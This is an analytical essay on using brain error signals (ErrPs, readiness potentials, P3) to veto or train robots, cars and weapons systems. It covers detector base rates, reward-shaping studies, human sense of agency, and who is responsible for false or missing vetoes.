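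### When mistakes are rare

The robots in these experiments made mistakes in about 30 percent of trials, but few people would buy a machine that did. Let *b* be the share of actions that are wrong, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *t* its specificity. Then

share of vetoes that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*))

Suppose a detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 80 percent. If 30 percent of the machine's actions are wrong, 63 percent of the detector's vetoes are right. If only 10 actions in 1,000 are wrong, the detector catches 8 of them but also stops 198 correct ones, so about 4 percent of its 206 vetoes are right, which is similar to the result for Ferrez and Millán's detector.

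The table shows what happens to those 1,000 actions under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct actions stopped | Vetoes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| One detector with a higher threshold | 2.6 | 9.9 | 21% |
| Two independent detectors that must agree | 6.4 | 39.6 | 14% |
| One detector, then the careful guard confirms | 7.6 | 9.9 | 43% |
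| The careful guard with a button and no detector | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

The second row assumes that the detector's scores for errors and correct actions follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold until specificity reaches 99 percent removes nearly all the false alarms, but sensitivity falls to 26 percent, so about three quarters of the errors get through.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues chose each person's threshold by maximizing sensitivity times specificity. This is a reasonable way to test a detector, but it doesn't account for how rare errors are or how serious each kind of detection mistake is.

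Requiring two detectors to agree works well only if they make mistakes independently. Two programs reading the same person's brain at the same moment would tend to make the same mistakes, because a weak response is hard for both to detect. A different kind of signal, such as gaze, makes a better check. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), people chose a robot's task by imagining movements and could cancel a misreading by looking away. Accuracy was 70 percent on recordings analyzed afterwards and 86 percent in live use. The paper attributes the higher live accuracy to the cancel option and the program's use of several overlapping readings, but doesn't separate their effects.

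Asking the careful guard to confirm each veto gives the highest share of correct vetoes in the table. The machine pauses 206 times, and the guard, who is wrong 5 percent of the time, decides whether to resume. The guard's decision takes another 780 ms, so the final decision on an error comes after about 1.6 seconds. A guard who judged every action without a detector would catch more errors and could answer sooner. The detector is useful mainly if the guard can't press a button for every objection or would tire of judging all 1,000 actions.

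Making actions reversible doesn't change these numbers, but it makes mistakes less harmful. One detector made 8 correct vetoes and 198 needless stops, so using it is worthwhile only if an error does at least 25 times as much harm as a needless stop. A warehouse robot could meet that condition. If each needless stop lasted 3.5 seconds, all 198 would take about 12 minutes, which might be an acceptable delay for preventing eight broken crates. The slow brain signal can also arrive after a reversible action and still be useful. For example, a spelling program can delete a wrong letter after it appears.

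Brain-controlled spelling programs also make many mistakes, so a larger share of the vetoes are right. ErrPs therefore become less useful as machines become more reliable.

### Using the signal to train a machine

Batzianoulis and colleagues thought their detector was too unreliable to steer a robot arm directly. It was right 83 percent of the time when it knew the moment of the joystick release, but only 70 percent when it had to monitor brain activity continuously. They used it to teach the robot instead. After each movement, the program gave the path a weight of

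weight = 1 − (estimated probability that the person's brain signaled an error)

The system used the weights to calculate how close to the obstacle each person would let the arm go, and planned the next path accordingly. It learned their preferences from fewer than five paths.

Those participants had already shown which paths they disliked by letting go of the joystick, a clearer signal than the EEG. The method would matter more for people who can't use a joystick, but all 13 participants were able-bodied.

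Training can use a weak signal because the machine can combine many responses before it changes anything, whereas a live veto has to rely on the first response. Suppose a detector is right 74 percent of the time and a person watches the same movement 11 times. If the detector's mistakes are independent, a majority of its 11 readings will be right about 96 percent of the time.

Rare errors also cause less trouble in training. With the 80 percent detector, a wrong movement gets a bad score 80 percent of the time and a correct one only 20 percent of the time, however rare wrong movements are. A program that averages the scores for each movement can tell the two apart if it makes the wrong movement often enough. But averaging doesn't help if the person is consistently mistaken about which movements are wrong.

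Researchers have used this idea for at least a decade. In the 2015 experiments in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*, devices started by moving at random and learned from the ErrPs of people watching them. The ErrP detector was right 73 to 74 percent of the time on average. Its accuracy stayed about the same as the devices made fewer errors, although rarer errors could in principle have changed people's responses.

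Two studies from 2025 used harder tasks with simulated robot arms. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained an arm to pick up a can and place it at a goal without hitting the objects around it. When the arm was rewarded only for success and penalized for collisions, it never succeeded in the last third of training. When the reward also included an ErrP score, the arm succeeded 39 percent of the time. It reached 54 percent when the reward also measured how closely it followed an ideal path, but someone had to design that reward by hand.

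Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, then tested how much the brain signal should count in a similar task. They used

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

where *p* is the detector's estimate of the probability that the person saw an error, and α is the weight of the brain signal. An action that probably looked wrong lowers the reward, and one that probably looked right raises it.

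| Weight α | Success rate (± standard deviation) | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| No brain signal | 22% ± 38 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% ± 43 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% ± 43 | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% ± 45 | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% ± 42 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% ± 32 | 1.9 |

The success rate rose from 22 to 37 percent at a weight of 0.3 and fell to 14 percent at 0.5. The researchers suggest that too much weight amplifies the noise in the brain signal and makes the robot overcautious. That is plausible, and the robot had the fewest collisions at 0.5. The researchers also credit small and moderate weights with reducing collisions, but their figures show more collisions at 0.1 and 0.2 than without the brain signal.

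The wide spreads make even the main result uncertain. If the 22 percent figure comes from five training runs, its standard error is about 17 percentage points, more than the 15-point gain. The earlier study also found that the highest weight it tried, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas and lengths of training, so there is no reason to expect one weight to suit every robot.

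Both studies used simulated robots that nobody watched, and replayed EEG from a public collection recorded while 12 people watched a different robot. To make the recordings useful, the researchers presumably matched the brain responses to errors with the simulated arm's bad moves. The computer would then have needed a way to identify bad moves without the EEG. The studies therefore test whether a robot can learn from a signal as noisy as an ErrP, but they don't show that a person's brain responses can give it new information.

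Training can also use much slower signals. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) proposes adding functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which uses light to track blood oxygen in the brain. Blood oxygen takes several seconds to change, which is far too slow for most vetoes but fast enough for training a machine that learns between tasks.

### Predicting the response without a person

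A program can also learn which situations provoke a brain response and then predict the response by itself. Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, recorded EEG from people driving in virtual reality. The car in front braked without warning every 4 to 7 seconds. The researchers recruited 32 people but left out 12 who got motion sickness or weren't engaged enough in the driving.

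The signal was a P3, a positive wave that appears 300 to 500 ms after a surprising event. It wasn't strictly an ErrP, because the driver hadn't necessarily seen anyone make a mistake. The researchers trained a network to predict from images of the road whether the wave would be strong, and it was right 82 percent of the time on data with about equal numbers of strong and weak responses. They then trained a simulated self-driving car, reducing its reward whenever the network predicted a strong response. In effect, the car learned to avoid situations that would have alarmed a driver.

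The table gives driving scores out of 100, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| With people's choices between video clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| With predicted brain responses | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In the braking task, the predicted responses were clearly better than ordinary rewards alone. They were also 13 points better than people's choices between clips, but that difference is much less certain because its standard error is about 22 points.

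It is also unclear how much the brain data contributed. The strongest responses probably came when the car in front was close and braking, so the network may have learned mainly to recognize that scene. The researchers didn't compare it with a network trained directly on scenes labeled as dangerous braking, which would have needed no EEG. That comparison would show whether the drivers' brain responses contained information about the danger that simple labels would miss.

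### Which loops could use these signals

A live ErrP veto suits machines that work at about human speed, make frequent mistakes that people can see at a glance, and can undo what they've done. Spelling programs fit this description well, and so do some robot arms for people with paralysis. The 2014 review *Errare machinale est* notes that experiments usually left at least two seconds between events. Knight Capital's servers made about 3,000 trades in two seconds. Even if a detector could handle faster events, its result would come too late for any stock exchange race.

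In missile defense, 830 ms would fit into a five-second window, but false alarms would be dangerous. In the earlier example, a missile has a 4 percent chance of getting past two shots that are each 80 percent reliable. If a detector with 80 percent specificity could cancel each shot, that chance would rise to 13 percent. The crew would also be watching symbols on a screen, so their brains could respond to a mistake only if the symbols showed it.

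Network defenders have little use for a live veto either. Someone who sees the software isolate the wrong laptop has time to reconnect it with a click, and a fast worm infects thousands of machines before anyone sees a mistake.

ErrPs could help train machines that act at any speed, because people can watch slowed-down recordings before the machine is put into use. A missile crew could watch simulated engagements, and a trader could watch a program's past orders. But they would also have time to say what was wrong, and a comment such as "that was a friendly aircraft" gives a machine much more information than an ErrP. The advantage of ErrPs in training is that they take less effort to provide. Zhuang and colleagues needed about 10 hours to collect 2,000 choices between video clips, or 18 seconds per choice, while their drivers produced a brain response every few seconds just by driving. Fitting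 EEG caps and discarding unusable recordings would offset some of the time saved.

A predicted response is the only one of these signals fast enough for a loop that leaves people no time to react. Zhuang and colleagues' driving network processes 204 images a second, or one about every 5 ms. That is still hundreds of times too slow for many exchange races, but a gun with a two-second window could use it. The network would then be another rule that people set in advance. It works only for the kinds of driving scene it learned from, and a version for missile defense would need recordings from crews who could recognize a mistaken shot when they saw one.

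## Whether a signal read before deliberation is a person's judgment

An error-related potential (ErrP) begins about 200 ms after a person sees a mistake, usually before they could decide what to do about it. A brain-computer link that acts on this signal is supposed to bring human judgment into machine-speed decisions, so it matters whether the signal is a judgment.

Speed can't settle this, because people judge many things well in a fraction of a second. Three tests are more useful:

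1. The response answers to reasons, meaning it would have been different if the person had understood the situation differently.
2. The person can revise it if they notice something new before it takes effect.
3. The person would own it afterwards as their view of the matter.

A response can pass all three tests and still be wrong.

A reflex fails the tests for judgment. Suppose the archive guard hears a loud bang and jerks a hand onto the stop button. The guard would have jumped even if the noise had nothing to do with a fire, couldn't have held the hand back, and would say afterwards that the hand slipped.

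An expert's trained intuition is much more plausibly the person's own judgment. An experienced radar operator may feel that a track looks wrong before being able to say why. The feeling depends on details such as a turn or a change of speed, so it responds to reasons even if the operator can't list them. The operator can drop the suspicion after another look, and would usually endorse it as their own.

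An error-related potential (ErrP) is less plausibly a person's judgment than an intuition is. It depends on what the person wants and expects, so it is responsive to reasons to some extent, but the person can't withdraw it. By the time a detector produces a result, at about 830 ms, the person may have realized that the machine was right, but the result still reflects the earlier response.

### Canceling a predicted movement

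A decision that a link reads just before a movement can be as responsive to reasons as any other. How early the link acts determines whether the person can still revise the decision. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a game that Blankertz and colleagues describe as a duel with a computer. Ten people faced a light and a button on the floor. They won a point if they pressed the button while the light was green, and lost one if they pressed it after the computer had turned the light red.

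At first the light turned red at random moments, and people won about two-thirds of the trials. The researchers then trained a program to recognize the readiness potential, a slow change in the EEG that can begin more than a second before a voluntary movement. When the program used this signal to time the red light, people won only about a third.

People rarely moved if the light turned red more than 200 ms before their calf muscle became active. If it turned red within those 200 ms, they couldn't help starting to move, though they sometimes stopped before pressing the button. If it turned red after the muscle was active, they usually completed the press.

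When nobody moved, the computer might have predicted a movement that the person wasn't planning. To check this, the researchers had it record its prediction without changing the light on 40 percent of trials, and many of those predictions came more than 200 ms before a real movement. They also found a second brain signal of preparation when people saw a red light and stayed still, but not when the red light had come at random. At least some people had therefore been preparing to move and canceled.

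*Probing for Intentions* cites another estimate of this point of no return, about 130 ms before the action. Neither figure necessarily marks the moment when the brain commits to acting. People need 200 to 250 ms to respond to any stop signal, so a red light that appears closer to the action than that may simply come too late for them to stop.

Blankertz and colleagues conclude that no critical action should depend on such a prediction, because acting on it takes away the person's last chance to reconsider, as acting on the early braking signal would for a driver. The point of no return probably also varies between movements, so a device can't simply wait until the person has passed it.

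The readiness potential may also be a poor guide to decisions that people care about. Players in the duel chose only when to press, and had little reason to prefer one moment to another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) compared arbitrary choices with considered ones in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. Eighteen people saw pairs of charities. In some blocks of trials they chose which charity should get $1,000, and in others each got $500 whichever key they pressed.

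The considered choices took 2.3 seconds on average, and the arbitrary ones took 1.0 second. The considered choices matched people's earlier ratings of the charities 91 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the arbitrary ones. A clear readiness potential came before the arbitrary choices, but the researchers found no reliable one before the considered choices. In the drift-diffusion model, a choice without reasons has almost no drift, so random noise carries the total to a threshold. Maoz and colleagues suggest that the readiness potential reflects this noise.

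The study had only 18 participants, so it could have missed a weak signal, and five of them did show a significant trend before considered choices. But if the result holds, a brain-computer link that acts only after detecting a readiness potential would work best for choices that people make without a reason.

### Feeling that the movement was one's own

People can feel that they made a movement when a machine caused it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked 12 people to tap a target as soon as it appeared on a screen. Electrodes on the forearm delivered a pulse that made the ring finger tap, at a random time between 200 ms before the target appeared and 400 ms after. People then rated each tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

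The average rating was about 1.3 when the pulse came just as the target appeared. It was 6.8 when the pulse came about 300 ms later, but the tap was then no faster than usual. Taps up to 80 ms faster than usual were rated 5.1 on average, and those about 160 ms faster were rated 1.9.

Kasahara and colleagues therefore recommend a gain of about 80 ms, roughly half of what a perfect link would save in the earlier example of a 450 ms choice. But 80 ms is the midpoint of the curve they fitted to the ratings, where people's feeling that they acted has already fallen by about half.

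In a second experiment, with 12 new people, the pulse came 160 ms after the target in every condition but one, where it came immediately. When people were trying to tap, they felt much more responsible for taps with the later pulse than for taps with the immediate one, though less than for taps they made unaided. When they relaxed and let the later pulse move the finger, they rated their responsibility at only 1.1 on average. Intending to tap changed how the movement felt, but the taps came about equally fast either way.

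*Myo Action* (Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which 12 people had to tap when a green light came on but not when a red one did. A pulse timed in the older way forced them to tap at red lights too, and they got only about half of the trials right. The new device waits until the person's own muscle starts to activate, then makes it contract faster. People using it got 89 percent right and felt in control, but it saved only about 23 ms in a simple reaction test and about 16 ms when people had to choose. Tapping was the only action in the task, so the device couldn't choose the wrong action for them.

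The outcome of an action can also change how responsible a person feels for it. In *Whose touch is this?* (Tajima, Nishida and colleagues, 2021), people answered two-choice questions while electrical stimulation sometimes pressed a button for them. When the person and the device chose the same answer, people felt more responsible if the answer was correct. When the choices differed, the feeling depended mainly on whether the person or the device had acted first.

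Someone might likewise claim a lucky veto as their own and disown one that went badly. The ownership test therefore has to be whether a person would stand by the response if they knew how it came about but didn't yet know the result.

### Errors that people don't notice

If an ErrP can occur without the person noticing a mistake, it can hardly count as that person's objection. Most of the evidence on awareness concerns the early negative wave and the later positive wave that follow people's own mistakes.

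Studies disagree on whether the early wave is larger when people notice their error. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, list eleven studies that found it equally large for noticed and unnoticed errors, and six that found it larger for noticed ones. Many researchers used to believe that the wave appeared whether or not people noticed the error, but Shalgi and Deouell suspected that participants in the eleven studies had half-noticed many errors without reporting them.

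In one experiment, people said after each response whether it was right, then bet money on that judgment. When they made an error but bet heavily that they were right, their brain response resembled the one after a correct answer. When they were unsure, it fell between the brain responses to correct answers and recognized errors.

*A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* maintains that the early wave occurs even when people are unaware of their error. It suggests that whatever produces the wave may then make people aware of the error, which would explain why larger waves go with awareness. *Detecting and correcting partial errors* describes cases in which people start the wrong response but give the right one. These partial errors produce the early wave without the later one, which suggests that people mostly don't notice them.

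People can also notice an error without producing the early wave. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the middle letter in a row, and told them that the letters around it always stood for a wrong answer. In a third of the trials, a pattern hid the middle letter completely. Someone who then pressed the key for the surrounding letters could know it was an error without knowing the right answer. Most participants could report such errors, and the later wave appeared without the early one.

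An ErrP is therefore an imperfect sign of what a person noticed. Detectors for machine errors usually use several hundred milliseconds of EEG, which may include activity related to awareness, but these experiments didn't test how people respond to a machine's mistakes. A supervisor might truthfully deny objecting to an action the detector stopped, or might notice a mistake that produces little signal.

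### Detectors on the Vincennes

Suppose ten people in the Vincennes's control room had worn EEG caps, and an ErrP from any of them could have blocked the missiles when Rogers decided to fire. Nearly everyone believed a hostile fighter was approaching, so firing matched what they expected and would probably have produced no ErrPs.

Shalgi and Deouell distinguish slips, in which people have the information they need to respond correctly, from mistakes, in which they don't. They point out that the lack of information that causes a mistake also makes it hard to detect. The correct altitude was available aboard the ship, but the people who believed the aircraft was descending hadn't taken it in. They might have produced strong ErrPs on learning that they had hit an airliner, but by then it was too late for a veto.

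The officer who had suggested that the aircraft was commercial might have been an exception. But that officer had already told the captain what might be wrong, and an ErrP would have conveyed the same objection less specifically.

The detectors might still have stopped the launch by accident. If each wrongly flags 20 percent of the events it should ignore, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false veto is 89 percent. The same system would block a justified shot at least as often. Requiring six of the ten detectors to agree would reduce the chance of a false veto to 0.6 percent, but a lone doubter could then no longer stop a launch.

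The signals could even have counted against the right decision. If Rogers had announced that he was holding fire, crew members who expected an attack might have produced ErrPs because he seemed to be making a mistake. A device that treated these ErrPs as objections would have put pressure on him to shoot.

### The case for trusting fast responses

Someone could reply that the three tests undervalue skill. A goalkeeper dives before having time to think, and people still credit the goalkeeper with the save. Years of practice shape such responses, and a rule that accepted only deliberation would exclude much of what experts know.

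Typing offers some evidence that skilled people can correct themselves without noticing. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, analyzed nearly 15,000 typing errors. People failed to report an error in 19 percent of the words they had corrected with the backspace key in one study, and in 10 percent in a second. In the second study, the researchers then asked directly about 394 of these corrections, and people still denied 241 of them.

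Forgetting doesn't explain the results well, because people would most easily forget corrections in the middle of a word, and the unreported corrections weren't concentrated there. But participants reported corrections in 825 trials where they hadn't pressed backspace, so some of their answers may have been careless, and the true number of unnoticed corrections could be lower.

Fast responses can reflect expertise, but only with suitable practice. Typists make thousands of keystrokes a day and see the results at once, whereas missile crews rarely face a real attack.

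ErrPs also don't depend on expertise, since people produce them without training. A detector can't distinguish an expert's hunch from a beginner's surprise or show what either thinks is wrong. An expert who can press a button or say "wait" can use the same intuition and still withdraw the objection.

A person could, however, decide beforehand to rely on the signal. Someone who has tried the detector and knows how often it is wrong might tell a robot to pause whenever the detector finds an ErrP. That rule can pass all three tests, because the person has reasons for it, can change it and would stand by it. The person made the judgment in advance when setting the rule, and the ErrP only triggers it.

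### Who answers for a misread or missing veto

Suppose a detector wrongly detects an ErrP and cancels a shot at an incoming missile, which then hits the ship, even though the person wearing the cap never objected. *When Thinking is Doing* argues that the law, which defines an action as a "willed bodily movement", should broaden that definition to include actions through a brain-computer interface, and treat them mostly like other actions. But a false veto involves no will, so a broader definition wouldn't by itself make the wearer responsible.

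*Culpability, Control, and Brain-Computer Interfaces* argues that people can assess a user's blame without first establishing whether the device read the user's intentions correctly. It compares the device to a complex but ordinary tool. On that view, an investigator would ask what the wearer knew and could control. A supervisor who chose a detector knowing it often raised false alarms might share the blame, while a sailor ordered to wear it would deserve much less. Most of the responsibility would fall on whoever set the threshold and let the detector cancel a shot, since they could have foreseen the false alarms.

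Maslen and Rainey, writing about devices that turn brain signals into speech, distinguish responsibility for an output from ownership of it. Ownership depends on whether the words represent the user well enough. The same distinction applies to a veto. A supervisor who left a faulty detector switched on could be partly responsible for a stop that didn't express anything they thought.

A missing veto is harder to investigate because the detector's log would look the same whether the supervisor looked away, trusted false information, or saw the mistake but produced a signal that the detector missed. Suppose a supervisor notices half of a machine's mistakes, and the detector flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Out of 100 mistakes, 50 would produce no veto, even though the supervisor noticed 10 of them.

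An organization could still treat the absence of a veto as approval and blame the supervisor when something goes wrong. On the Vincennes, a log showing no ErrPs would have made a mistaken crew look like ten people who had each independently approved the shot. Whoever introduces such a detector should state in advance that a missing veto is not consent, and name the person who is responsible for letting the machine continue when there is no veto.
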